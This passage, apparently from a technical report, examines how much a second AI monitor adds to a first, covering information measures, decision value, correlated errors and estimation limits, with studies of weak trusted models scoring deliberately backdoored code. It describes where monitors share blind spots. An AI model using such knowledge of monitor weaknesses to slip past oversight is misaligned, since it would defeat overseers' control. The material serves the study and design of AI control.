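In the audit example, $C$ caught 14 of the 20 bad actions that $B$ missed, its false alarms were unrelated to $B$'s, and it was worth 216. Now suppose both monitors run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes. $C$ still catches 70 bad actions and raises 495 false alarms. But 68 of its catches are among the 80 bad actions that $B$ catches, only 2 are among the 20 that $B$ misses, and 400 of its false alarms coincide with $B$'s.

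| Flagged by | Bad | Harmless | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 68 | 400 | 14.5% |
| $B$ only | 12 | 95 | 11.2% |
| $C$ only | 2 | 95 | 2.06% |
| Neither | 18 | 9,310 | 0.19% |

Among the actions that only $C$ flagged, the share that are bad is barely above the 2% threshold. Auditing these actions costs 97 and prevents two misses that would have cost 100, so $C$ is worth 3. If $C$ had caught only one of the bad actions that $B$ missed, it would be worth nothing. Testing $C$ separately would show no change, because its own error rates are the same as before.

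This version differs from the original in both the misses and the false alarms. Changing one at a time shows which of them matters:

| Caught by $C$, of the 20 that $B$ misses | Shared false alarms | Both give the same verdict | $I(Y;C\mid B)$, nats | Value of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | 90.2% | 0.0116 | 216 |
| 2 | 25 | 90.5% | 0.0122 | 0 |
| 14 | 400 | 97.7% | 0.0053 | 591 |
| 2 | 400 | 98.0% | 0.0003 | 3 |

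$C$ loses value because its misses overlap with those of $B$. Overlap in false alarms makes $C$ more valuable here, because the 14 extra catches then require 95 wasted audits instead of 470. If the actions that only $C$ flagged are worth auditing, the value of $C$ is 49 for each bad action it catches that $B$ missed, minus 1 for each new false alarm.

The overall rate of agreement is a very poor guide to the value of $C$. The monitors agree on 97.7% of actions when $C$ is worth 591 and on 98.0% when it is worth 3. Even the conditional mutual information can rank the cases wrongly. In the second row, $C$ gives a lot of information by splitting the actions that $B$ flagged into a group that is 73% bad and a group that is 2.5% bad, but the overseer audits both groups anyway.

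When reviewers are scarce, the overlap in false alarms matters more. If the overseer can do only 81 audits, $C$ is useful for picking out the most suspicious of the actions that $B$ flagged. It was worth about 2,240 in the original example, and would be worth about 2,400 if the monitors shared misses but not false alarms. If they shared both, $C$ would be worth only about 25, because a flag from both monitors would be hardly more reliable than a flag from $B$.

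### Interaction information

A common way to measure overlap is to compare the information $C$ provides alone with the information it adds to $B$:

$$I(Y;C) - I(Y;C|B).$$

This is the *interaction information*, also called co-information (some authors reverse the sign). It is 0.693 nats if both channels are copies of the fair coin flip the overseer wants to know, since the second copy adds nothing. It is −0.693 nats for the exclusive-or pair, where the channels are two independent coins and the label is whether they differ.

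The interaction information is about 0.003 nats in the original audit example and 0.0143 nats in the version with shared mistakes, so in the second version $C$ repeats about 98% of the 0.0146 nats it provides alone.

The two monitors in the original example overlap even though they make their mistakes independently. The overlap can also be written as $I(B;C) - I(B;C|Y)$, and the second term is zero when the errors are independent given the label. This leaves $I(B;C)$, the dependence between two flags that both respond to misbehaviour. Because mutual information can't be negative, channels with independent errors always overlap at least slightly unless their flags are unrelated.

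A well-known weakness of interaction information is that it mixes redundancy and synergy, as Williams and Beer (2010) explain in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. Redundancy raises the value and synergy lowers it, so a value near zero may mean that the channels have neither or equal amounts of both.

Suppose the label consists of two yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and $B$ reveals one fact while $C$ reveals the other. Each channel provides 0.693 nats alone and the two provide 1.386 together, so the interaction information is zero. Now suppose that both channels reveal the first fact, and the second fact is whether two coins differ, where $B$ shows one coin and $C$ shows the other. These quantities stay the same, but the channels now duplicate each other on the first fact, and the second can be learned only by combining them.

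### Splitting the information into parts

Williams and Beer's remedy is *partial information decomposition*, which divides the information in two channels into redundancy $R$, a part $U_B$ that is unique to $B$, a part $U_C$ that is unique to $C$, and synergy $S$:

$$I(Y;B) = R + U_B, \qquad I(Y;C) = R + U_C,$$
$$I(Y;B,C) = R + U_B + U_C + S.$$

All the information is redundant in the copied-coin example and synergistic in the exclusive-or example. In general, there are three equations and four unknowns, so Shannon's theory doesn't determine how the information divides into the four parts unless one of them is defined separately.

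Williams and Beer define the redundancy between two channels in terms of how much each one reduces the surprise of each value of the label on average. For each value, they take the smaller of the two reductions, and then they average over the label's values. This compares how much information the channels provide about each value, but not whether they provide the same information. If the label is a pair of independent fair coin flips and each channel shows one of them, the definition counts one bit as redundant, even though the channels share no information. Other researchers raised this objection soon after the measure appeared, as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) recount in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*.

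*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) defines unique information in terms of decisions instead. $C$ has unique information relative to $B$ if there is some decision problem in which a person who sees only $C$ does better than a person who sees only $B$. The paper measures the amount as the smallest $I(Y;C|B)$ over all joint distributions of $Y$, $B$ and $C$ that leave the distributions of the pairs $(Y,B)$ and $(Y,C)$ unchanged.

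An example adapted from Williams and Beer shows how much the definitions can differ. An action is equally likely to be harmless, theft or sabotage. $B$ detects every theft and nothing else, and $C$ does the same for sabotage.

| Nats | Williams and Beer | Bertschinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.405 | 0.174 |
| Unique to $B$ | 0.231 | 0.462 |
| Unique to $C$ | 0.231 | 0.462 |
| Synergy | 0.231 | 0 |
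| Added by $C$ to $B$ | 0.462 | 0.462 |

The two detectors have synergy under Williams and Beer's definition because only both together can establish that an action is harmless. They have none under the other definition, because here each detector's separate behaviour determines how they behave jointly.

The last row must be the same in both columns, because subtracting the first equation from the third gives $I(Y;C|B) = U_C + S$ under either definition. An overseer who only wants to know how much information $C$ adds therefore doesn't need to choose between them. The split matters more when planning for failures, because losing either channel removes the synergistic information but leaves the redundant information.

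Under Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, the unique information of $C$ is the least that $C$ could add to $B$, given the results of testing each channel separately. Such tests measure each channel's relationship with the label but not how their mistakes coincide. In all four versions of the audit example, the unique information of $C$ is zero, because the error rates of $C$ are consistent with its being a noisy copy of $B$. By this definition, everything $C$ adds is therefore synergy, and the redundancy is 0.0146 nats whether or not the monitors miss the same actions. An overseer who reported only the redundancy would leave out the overlap that reduced the value of $C$ from 216 to 3.

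Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to defining redundancy and find no consensus, partly because some of the properties people want are incompatible. One of these properties, the identity axiom, requires the redundancy of two channels to equal their mutual information when the label is simply the pair of channels. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no decomposition can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms without allowing negative parts. The conflict appears with three channels, for example when two report independent coin flips and the third records whether they differ, so that any two determine the third.

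### Complements and substitutes

Information can rise while value falls, so it also makes sense to define overlap by value. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals substitutes if each is worth less when the other is available, and complements if each is worth more. They require this to hold in every decision problem. Complements therefore always satisfy

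$$V(B,C) \ge V(B) + V(C),$$

and for substitutes the inequality is reversed.

Blackwell's theorem makes it possible to check every decision problem at once by comparing two lotteries. In the first, the overseer has an even chance of seeing both channels or neither. In the second, the overseer has an even chance of seeing only $B$ or only $C$. The first lottery is worth half of $V(B,C)$, and the second is worth half of $V(B) + V(C)$. The channels are therefore complements exactly when the second lottery is a garbling of the first, and substitutes exactly when the first is a garbling of the second.

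Many pairs of monitors are substitutes for some decisions and complements for others. With the original audit losses, $C$ is worth 2,935 alone but only 216 when added to $B$, so the two are substitutes. Suppose instead that the overseer has to block actions rather than audit them, and that blocking is justified only when the chance of misbehaviour is above 50%. Each monitor alone is then worthless, but flags from both raise the chance to 69%. With both monitors, the overseer blocks 81 actions, 56 of them bad and 25 harmless, so the monitors are now complements. If they make the same mistakes, however, even a double flag means only a 14.5% chance of misbehaviour, and the pair is worthless for blocking too.

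*Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines the value of signals relative to one stated decision problem. This is usually more practical than seeking a verdict that covers every problem, which an overseer doesn't need if they know what decision the channels will serve.

### Choosing channels one at a time

There are 42,504 ways to choose five monitors from a list of 24. A greedy procedure avoids testing them all. It picks the most informative monitor first, then repeatedly adds the one that provides the most information beyond those already chosen, until it has five.

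Krause and Guestrin (2005), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, show that if the channels are independent given the label, the greedy set provides at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. For a set of two, the guarantee is 75%. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better constant fraction than 63% for the general class of problems they study. When channels have different costs, the overseer can rank them by information per unit of cost. The 63% guarantee then holds if the procedure also tries every starting set of three channels.

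The proof relies on *submodularity*, or diminishing returns, which means that a channel adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. The exclusive-or pair breaks this condition. Each channel in the pair provides nothing on its own, so a greedy procedure might choose neither.

Krause and Guestrin's selection rule also shows why it is risky to choose the monitor that disagrees most with the existing ones. For channels that are independent given the label,

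$$I(Y;C|B) = H(C|B) - H(C|Y).$$

The first term measures how hard $C$ is to predict from $B$, and the second measures the noise in $C$, or how hard $C$ is to predict from the truth. If a monitor flags actions at random, the first term may be large, but the second cancels it. Krause and Guestrin describe a similar problem with temperature sensors in a building. Choosing the sensors that are hardest to predict from one another tends to favour those at the edge of the area, where part of their range is wasted.

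The guarantee applies to information, not to value in general. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), an extended version of related work by Krause and Guestrin, proves that decision value can have increasing returns even when channels are independent given the label, because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. In the blocking example, a greedy procedure that ranked channels by value would rate both monitors worthless and stop. Greedy selection is best justified when the errors are independent and the goal is to reduce log loss. For other goals, the overseer can use it to make a shortlist, but should then calculate the value of the shortlisted sets, including pairs of channels that look worthless separately.

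### How many independent sources a group is worth

If every new monitor shares some of its errors with the others, there is a limit to what the group can achieve. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this for sources that estimate an unknown quantity. Let each of $n$ estimates have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of errors have correlation $r$. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of

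$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}.$$

An average of $m$ independent estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the group is worth, which Broomell and Budescu restate in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$. Averaging removes the errors that are particular to each source but not the error they all share.

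| Error correlation | Two sources | Five sources | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler note that such upper bounds tend to be remarkably low, so the value of consulting more sources may level off well below that of perfect information. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same $1/r$ limit in a model of equally correlated experts who report probabilities.

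The formula assumes unbiased numerical estimates, equal accuracy, and the same known correlation between every pair of errors. Clemen and Winkler mainly consider jointly normal errors, whose correlations fully describe their dependence.

The effect of correlated errors depends on whether the sources are equally accurate. Suppose one source has an error variance of 1 and a second has a variance of 4. If their errors are independent, the best combination of the two has a variance of 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second source leaves the variance at 1. But at a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 0.54, because the overseer can give the less accurate source a negative weight and so subtract much of the error it shares with the more accurate one.

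Yes-or-no flags don't fit the model either. In the audit example with shared mistakes, the second monitor's value falls by almost 99%. The correlation between the two monitors' misses is about 0.65, so the formula would count the pair as 1.21 independent monitors, which wrongly suggests that the second still makes a modest contribution.

An overseer can also create correlation by accident. If the second monitor sees the first one's verdict before giving its own, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on AI agents whose evidence overlaps, cites earlier work on the same problem in networks whose members exchange estimates. A member's estimate can come back to it as part of another member's estimate. If it treats that estimate as independent, it counts some observations twice and becomes overconfident.

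### An experiment with 24 monitors

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) measured overlap among real trusted monitors, which are weaker models that score the actions of a stronger model the overseer doesn't trust. Jha gave 24 openly available language models 1,375 solutions to programming problems, 172 of which contained a deliberate backdoor. The models had between 0.36 and 32 billion parameters and came from nine families, defined by who originally trained them. Each model was asked whether the code had a backdoor, and its suspicion score was the log-odds it gave to "yes" over "no".

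Jha measured a monitor's skill by how well it ranked backdoored code above honest code at false positive rates of up to 10%. Random ranking scores 0.05 on this measure and perfect ranking scores 1. The monitors ranged from 0.028 to 0.803. Jha measured agreement by correlating the scores that the two monitors in each of the 276 pairs gave to the backdoored samples.

The more skilled monitors agreed more with the rest, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between skill and average agreement. Noisy scores would produce some of this pattern on their own, because noise weakens any correlation. The correlation fell to 0.65 when Jha controlled for the spread of each monitor's scores, and to 0.68 among the 18 monitors that did better than chance.

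People who build panels of monitors often choose members with low average agreement. In Jha's data, agreement had almost no relationship with how much a two-monitor panel gained over its better member when the panel averaged their scores. The rank correlation was 0.05. To find out why, Jha split each monitor's score on a backdoored sample into two parts:

$$\text{score} = \lambda \times \text{detectability} + \text{error}.$$

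A sample's detectability is how easy its backdoor is to find. The weight $\lambda$ measures how closely a monitor's scores follow detectability, and the error is specific to that monitor and sample. Two monitors can agree because both respond to the easier backdoors or because their errors are alike. Agreement due to detectability had a correlation of −0.25 with the panel's gain, and agreement due to similar errors had a correlation of +0.26, so the two nearly cancel in total agreement. The first correlation was negative and the second positive in seven of eight evaluations, six of which used backdoors written by different AI models.

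Monitors' skill correlated with their agreement about which backdoors were easy (0.53) but not with the similarity of their errors (−0.01). The low agreement among weak monitors was therefore largely noise, and choosing monitors for low agreement tends to select weak ones. Jha tested this by choosing panels of three on one set of backdoors and scoring them on another. Panels chosen for skill alone scored 0.723, slightly below the best single monitor's 0.733. Panels chosen only for low agreement scored 0.068, barely better than chance. Choosing panels by error similarity alone didn't help either.

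Mixing model families had no detectable benefit. When Jha paired a monitor with a partner of similar skill, a partner from another family made the panel 0.008 worse on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each family had one to six members, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

Two of Jha's own results also changed with the choice of monitors. In a pool of 22 monitors, agreement was 0.104 higher within families than between them, a statistically significant gap. After Jha added two monitors, the gap fell to 0.064 and was no longer significant. One of the two was a fairly skilled model from a family that had previously had only weak members, and it agreed with skilled monitors from other families. Part of the apparent family effect had come from which families contained the skilled monitors. An even earlier pool, whose best monitor scored only 0.23, had given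 a null result that Jha also withdrew.

On average, Jha's panels did worse than their best member, and more skilled panels fell further short. Unlike an ideal overseer, the panels gave every member equal weight, so a weak monitor could reduce the benefit of a strong one. The results are good evidence against adding a monitor to an average just because it disagrees with the others, but they don't measure $I(Y;C|B)$. With learned weights, the weaker monitors might have been of some use. Jha also tested only one kind of sabotage, and only models much smaller than those at the frontier.

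### Why raw agreement misleads

In Clemen and Winkler's formula, $r$ is the correlation between the monitors' errors. Agreement between monitors should not be used as $r$, because monitors also agree when they are right.

Suppose each monitor's scores depend partly on the truth and partly on noise that is independent across monitors. The truth accounts for 60% of the variance in a skilled monitor's scores and 10% in a weak monitor's. The correlation between scores is then 0.6 for two skilled monitors and 0.1 for two weak ones, although their errors are uncorrelated in both cases. If $r$ is the correlation between scores, the formula counts five skilled monitors as 1.47 independent sources and five weak ones as 3.57, when the correct count is five for both groups.

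Even the right count isn't enough to tell which group is better, because it is measured in units of one member's accuracy. Averaging five of the weak monitors gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.56, while a single skilled monitor has a ratio of 1.5 and five of them reach 7.5.

The same confusion can arise with people. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast advertising sales. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, and by the formula, 13 forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. But some of the agreement must reflect real changes in sales. Broomell and Budescu's model shows that low agreement can be just as misleading. If two judges give the same weights to the same facts, and each adds random error with the same variance as their error-free judgements, their correlation is only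 0.5. They look fairly independent, even though they have the same evidence.

Looking only at bad actions, as Jha did, removes the agreement that comes from the label itself, but not the agreement that comes from some bad actions being easier to catch than others. Jha calls this remaining agreement signal, but for an overseer it is also a form of overlap, since monitors that easily catch the same backdoors will tend to miss the same hard ones. This fits the negative correlation between the remaining agreement and the panel's gain. The overseer can avoid the problem by measuring how many bad actions $C$ would catch among those that $B$ misses, and how many new false alarms $C$ would raise.

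*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also separates agreement from accuracy. Its measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if each kept its accuracy but they made their mistakes independently. The paper found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that similarity can bias oversight, because a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* notes.

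This seems to conflict with Jha's finding that errors were no more alike among skilled monitors, but the two may define errors differently. If two monitors both miss a well-hidden backdoor, that would be a shared mistake under Goel and colleagues' approach, but a result of the sample's difficulty in Jha's model. On either account, a second highly capable model may not catch what the first one misses.

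### Evidence that diversity helps

The strongest evidence for diverse monitors comes from Koran and colleagues' *Ensemble monitoring for AI control* (2026), whose data Jha reused. They built twelve monitors from GPT-4.1-mini by varying prompts and fine-tuning. By Jha's account, 94.6% of the diverse five-monitor panels beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. The best diverse panel of three gained 2.4 times as much as three copies of the same monitor.

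Koran and colleagues also found that panels chosen purely for diversity did worse than panels chosen at random, because poor monitors often disagree with the others by being wrong. Their diverse panels of five didn't consistently beat GPT-5.1, a much stronger single monitor.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Koran and colleagues compare a panel with a standard single monitor, while Jha compares it with the best of its own members. When Jha varied the prompts of one small model and made a comparison like Koran and colleagues', the best panel scored 0.226 against 0.149 for the standard prompt, a gain of 52%. The best single prompt scored 0.228, so an overseer using the standard prompt would gain about as much by switching to the best prompt as by switching to the panel, and would need only one monitor.

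There is also some evidence that measuring diversity in a way that adjusts for accuracy can help predict which panels will work. Jha cites a 2026 study by Ali of language models that vote on answers. In that study, the raw correlation between the models' correct answers explained at most 9% of the variation in how much voting helped, while a version adjusted for accuracy explained 67%.

Channels of different kinds may complement each other better than two language models that read the same code. For example, the probe and classifier that Kramár and colleagues combined for Gemini were weak against different attacks. Neither Jha nor Koran and colleagues tested such a combination, because all their monitors were language models.

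## Estimating the gain from limited data

The calculations so far assumed that the overseer knows both channels' error rates exactly. A real overseer has to estimate them from labelled actions, and when misbehaviour is rare, several thousand actions may include only a few dozen bad ones. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they estimate whether adding a blood test would improve predictions of a disease based on age and symptoms, and much of the best advice on measuring such gains comes from medicine.

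### Comparing predictors with and without the channel

The overseer should fix $B$, the decision and the losses before looking at any results, then fit one predictor of misbehaviour on $B$ and another on $B$ and $C$ together, and compare them on held-out cases. Both predictors should be the same kind of model and get the same amount of tuning, or the one with $C$ may score better only because someone built it more carefully. All the actions from one agent run should go on the same side of the train-test split, because a predictor trained on half of a run will predict the other half unusually well.

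The overseer compares the predictors by log loss and by decision loss. In the audit example, the decision loss is the total loss from audits and misses when the overseer audits every action whose predicted probability is above 2%. This cut-off has to be calculated from the losses assigned to an audit and a miss, because choosing the one that performs best on the test cases would make the more flexible predictor look better than it is.

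Decision loss also depends on calibration, which means that among actions given a 3% chance of being bad, about 3% are. If the predictor with $C$ ranked every action correctly but gave probabilities half what they should be, the actions that only $C$ flagged would get 1.4% instead of 2.9%. The overseer would leave them alone, and $C$ would appear to be worth nothing.

Rank-based scores such as AUROC can't detect this fault. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC on 894 new patients was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

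### What the log-loss difference measures

An imperfect predictor has a higher expected log loss than an ideal one with the same evidence. Let $\epsilon_B$ be this excess for the predictor that has only $B$, and $\epsilon_{BC}$ for the one that has both. The difference in log loss then estimates

$$I(Y;C|B) + \epsilon_B - \epsilon_{BC}.$$

A poor baseline inflates the estimate. Suppose the baseline predictor in the audit example ignores $B$'s flag and always forecasts 1%, for a log loss of 0.0560 nats, while the other predictor uses both flags perfectly and gets 0.0259. $C$ would appear to add 0.030 nats, but its true gain is 0.0116. Errors in the other predictor lower the estimate. If the baseline is perfect but the other predictor gives actions flagged by both monitors a 20% chance of being bad instead of 69%, the estimate falls to 0.0070.

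So the log-loss difference can be larger or smaller than the information in $C$, even with unlimited test data. It measures how much these particular predictors gain, which is close to the usable information discussed earlier and is often what the overseer needs to know. To see how much of the gain comes from a weak baseline, the overseer can improve the baseline and repeat the comparison.

### Why counting makes useless channels look informative

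With few possible scores, the overseer can skip the predictors, count how often each combination of label and scores occurs, and put the observed shares into the formula for $I(Y;C|B)$. This *plug-in* estimate is biased upwards. Even if $C$ is useless, its scores will differ a little by chance between the bad and harmless actions in the sample. These differences raise the estimate above zero, and because the estimate can't be negative, the errors don't cancel out across samples.

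According to *Ranking by Dependence* (2012), the leading term of the bias in mutual information is the table's degrees of freedom divided by $2N$, where $N$ is the number of cases. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) shows that the conditional version also has a positive leading bias. If each monitor gives one of ten scores and the label is yes or no, each level of $B$ contributes $(10-1)\times(2-1) = 9$ degrees of freedom, which makes 90 in all. An uninformative $C$ therefore appears to carry about

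$$\frac{90}{2N} = \frac{45}{N}\ \text{nats}.$$

At $N = 1{,}000$ this is 0.045 nats, about four times the true figure for $C$ in the audit example.

The formula assumes that every cell of the table contains a reasonable number of cases. If only 1% of 1,000 actions are bad, the ten bad actions are spread over 100 combinations of scores, so most combinations have none. With scores spread evenly, the average bias is then closer to 0.018 nats, which is still 1.5 times the true figure. Reducing each monitor's score to a flag cuts the degrees of freedom from 90 to 2 and the bias to about 0.001 nats, but also discards any extra information in the finer scores.

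Holding out test cases reverses the sign of the error. If the overseer uses the shares from 1,000 training cases as a predictor, estimating the 90 extra numbers raises its loss on new cases by about $45/N$ nats when the cells are well filled. A useless $C$ then appears to carry −0.045 nats. This is the safer mistake, because the overseer can tell from a negative figure that the predictor has overfitted. The overseer should also smooth the shares, since a single bad action in a cell where the training data had none makes the log loss infinite.

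Subtracting the expected bias from the plug-in estimate works when the table is well filled but fails when it is sparse. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) recommends this correction for tests of independence, especially with 200 cases or fewer. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied several corrections to tables of neural-network activations. Where cases were sparse, the standard correction subtracted up to 6.5 bits and gave estimates as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Other corrections also failed there, but their estimates looked plausible.

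Shuffling avoids the need for a formula. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a study of what brain recordings reveal about a stimulus, recomputed the information 100 times with the stimuli in random order and subtracted the result. For an added channel, the overseer should shuffle $C$ only among actions with the same value of $B$. Shuffling the labels across all actions would also destroy the relationship between $B$ and $Y$, so it would test a different claim.

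### Two limits that no estimator can escape

Better statistics can't remove every difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that take $N$ samples and return a figure that the true mutual information exceeds with 99% confidence, whatever the underlying distribution. They prove that for any such method and at least 50 samples, the figure is at most

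$$2\ln N + 5$$

nats with a probability of at least 96%. This is 18.8 nats for 1,000 samples and only 32.6 for a million.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. If a set has far more than $N^2$ equally likely members, $N$ draws from it will probably contain no repeats. The sample then looks the same whether the set has 100 times $N^2$ members or vastly more. A method that must be right for every distribution has to allow for the smaller set, whose entropy is about $2\ln N$ plus a constant. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can't be higher than this.

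The theorem rarely matters for a yes-or-no label, because no channel can give more than $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, about it. It matters for the information between two long texts, such as a chain of thought and the output that follows. To guarantee that two texts share 200 bits, a method would need at least about $10^{29}$ samples. Any estimate that large depends on assumptions about the texts or on a language model's estimates of their probabilities. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large values as the difference between two log losses, which comes with no guarantee.

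Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, without assumptions, an overseer cannot even tell whether $C$ adds any information when $B$ is continuous. If a statistical test has at most a 5% chance of a false positive for every distribution in which $C$ is useless given $B$, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting a useful $C$, no matter how useful $C$ is or how large the sample.

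The gain is hard to estimate when $B$ is continuous because no two actions have exactly the same value of $B$. If a bad action and a harmless one have nearly equal values of $B$ but different values of $C$, the tiny difference in $B$ might explain the difference in $C$. In principle, the seventh decimal place of the first monitor's score might determine both the label and $C$. This is usually absurd, but ruling it out requires assuming something about how smoothly the label and $C$ vary with $B$.

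The problem does not arise if $B$ is a simple flag, because the overseer can test whether $C$ is related to the label among flagged actions and again among the rest. Rounding a continuous score to ten levels also makes testing possible, but the test then shows whether $C$ adds information to the rounded score rather than the full one. An exact copy of $B$, for example, adds nothing to the full score, but the test can still detect a gain because the copy restores the digits that rounding removed.

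Shah and Peters propose a test with more transparent assumptions. The overseer predicts the label from $B$, separately predicts $C$ from $B$, and checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/N$ as data accumulate. It can still miss a useful channel. If $B$ and $C$ are independent fair coin flips and the label is whether they differ, the errors have a positive correlation for one value of $B$ and an equal negative one for the other. These average to zero, even though $C$ determines the label once $B$ is known.

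Comparing the losses of two fixed predictors on new cases requires no assumption of this sort. The overseer only has to estimate an average over cases and can calculate an ordinary confidence interval for it. However, the result applies only to these two predictors, not to all the information in $C$.

### Intervals when few actions are bad

In the audit example, $C$ catches 14 of the 20 bad actions that $B$ misses. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 48% to 85%. With the 470 extra false alarms held fixed, the value of $C$ could be anywhere from about 0 to 370. An overseer with 10,000 labelled actions would barely know whether $C$ is worth having, because the catch rate is estimated from only 20 of them.

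That interval also treats the number of bad actions that $B$ misses as known, although the count of 20 is subject to chance. The overseer can allow for this by looking at the 484 actions that only $C$ flagged, of which 14 were bad. The interval for the share that are bad is then 1.7% to 4.8%, which corresponds to a value between about −65 and 680. The value can now be negative because the interval is for a fixed rule of auditing everything that $C$ flags. An ideal overseer who knew that this rule lost money would stop following it.

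Only these 484 actions need labels, rather than all 10,000. The overseer makes the same choice on every other action with or without $C$, so the other labels don't affect the difference in decision loss. This also avoids having to search for the six bad actions among the 8,941 that neither monitor flagged. A random sample of 500 of those would usually contain none of the six.

The log-loss difference depends on rare cases too. In a test on 1,000 actions, the 95% interval around the true 0.0116 nats would run from about 0.001 to 0.022, and about 90% of the variance would come from the 1% of actions that are bad. These intervals treat actions as independent. If several bad actions come from the same run, the overseer should resample whole runs, which usually gives a wider interval.

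Choosing among several candidates on the same cases creates a further bias. Suppose 20 proposed monitors each catch exactly 48% of the bad actions that $B$ missed, which is the break-even rate, so none is worth anything. If their catches are independent, the best of them will appear to be worth about 200 on average, nearly as much as $C$. The overseer should test the winner again on fresh cases.

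### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Given such wide intervals, an overseer could refuse any channel whose estimated value isn't significantly above zero. For an 80% chance of meeting this standard, $C$ would need about 45,000 labelled actions, or about 2,200 if the overseer labels only the actions that $C$ alone flags. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue against this rule for medical models. They describe a hypothetical model for deciding which men should have a prostate biopsy. In a test on 600 patients, the model would spare 9 in 100 a biopsy, after allowing for the cancers it would miss, but the improvement isn't statistically significant. At a lower risk threshold, even 250,000 patients would be too few to establish a gain reliably.

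The argument is that a decision can't wait. Someone who has to catch one of two buses should take the one more likely to reach the station on time, even if the evidence for it is weak. The amount of uncertainty matters instead for deciding whether to collect more data.

The same reasoning favours adding $C$ if it is free to run. If we treat the estimate of 216 as normally distributed with a standard error of 185, and start with no view about the true value, there is a 12% chance that auditing $C$'s extra flags loses money. But those losses would be small, and knowing the true value in advance would save only about 11 per 10,000 actions on average. Another 484 labels would therefore not recover their cost until the overseer had handled at least 440,000 actions. Adopting $C$ also produces labels, because every extra audit shows whether the flag was right. The case for adding $C$ is weaker if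 it costs nearly 200 to run, or if most earlier proposals of this kind turned out to be useless.

### Decision curves and the reclassification index

When the overseer doesn't know the cost of a miss precisely, one estimate of value isn't enough. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, addressed this problem for medical models by calculating *net benefit* at every plausible threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

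$$\text{net benefit} = \beta\pi - \alpha(1-\pi)\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Here $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the true and false positive rates, $\pi$ is the base rate, and $t$ is the probability above which acting is worthwhile. The threshold $t$ determines what fraction of a true catch each false alarm counts as. At $t = 2\%$, one true catch is worth 49 false alarms.

Multiplied by 10,000, net benefit is the number of bad actions caught with no false alarms that would be equally good:

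| Threshold | Cost of a miss | $B$ alone | $B$ and $C$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 25.0 | 53.3 | 28.3 |
| 3.3% | 30 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 0 |
| 2% | 50 | 69.9 | 74.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 77.5 | 89.2 | 11.6 |

The gain of 4.4 at a threshold of 2% is again 216 divided by 49. An overseer with uncertain costs can plot both columns over the whole range of thresholds to see where $C$ helps.

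The *net reclassification index*, which became a popular way to measure the gain from a new marker in medicine, is also a cautionary example. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* explains that the index is based on the idea that a good marker should raise the predicted risk of people who have the event and lower it for people who don't. The version without risk categories adds the net share of people with the event whose predicted risk rises to the net share of people without it whose predicted risk falls, so its maximum is 2.

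A predictor can score well on this index without any new evidence. Suppose we exaggerate $B$'s predictions in the audit example, raising the predicted risk from 13.9% to 30% for flagged actions and lowering it from 0.2% to 0.05% for the others. The predicted risk rises for 80% of bad actions and falls for 20%, a net 0.6. It falls for 95% of harmless actions and rises for 5%, a net 0.9. The index is therefore 1.5, although the overseer still audits the same 575 actions and the log loss has risen from 0.0375 to 0.0430 nats.

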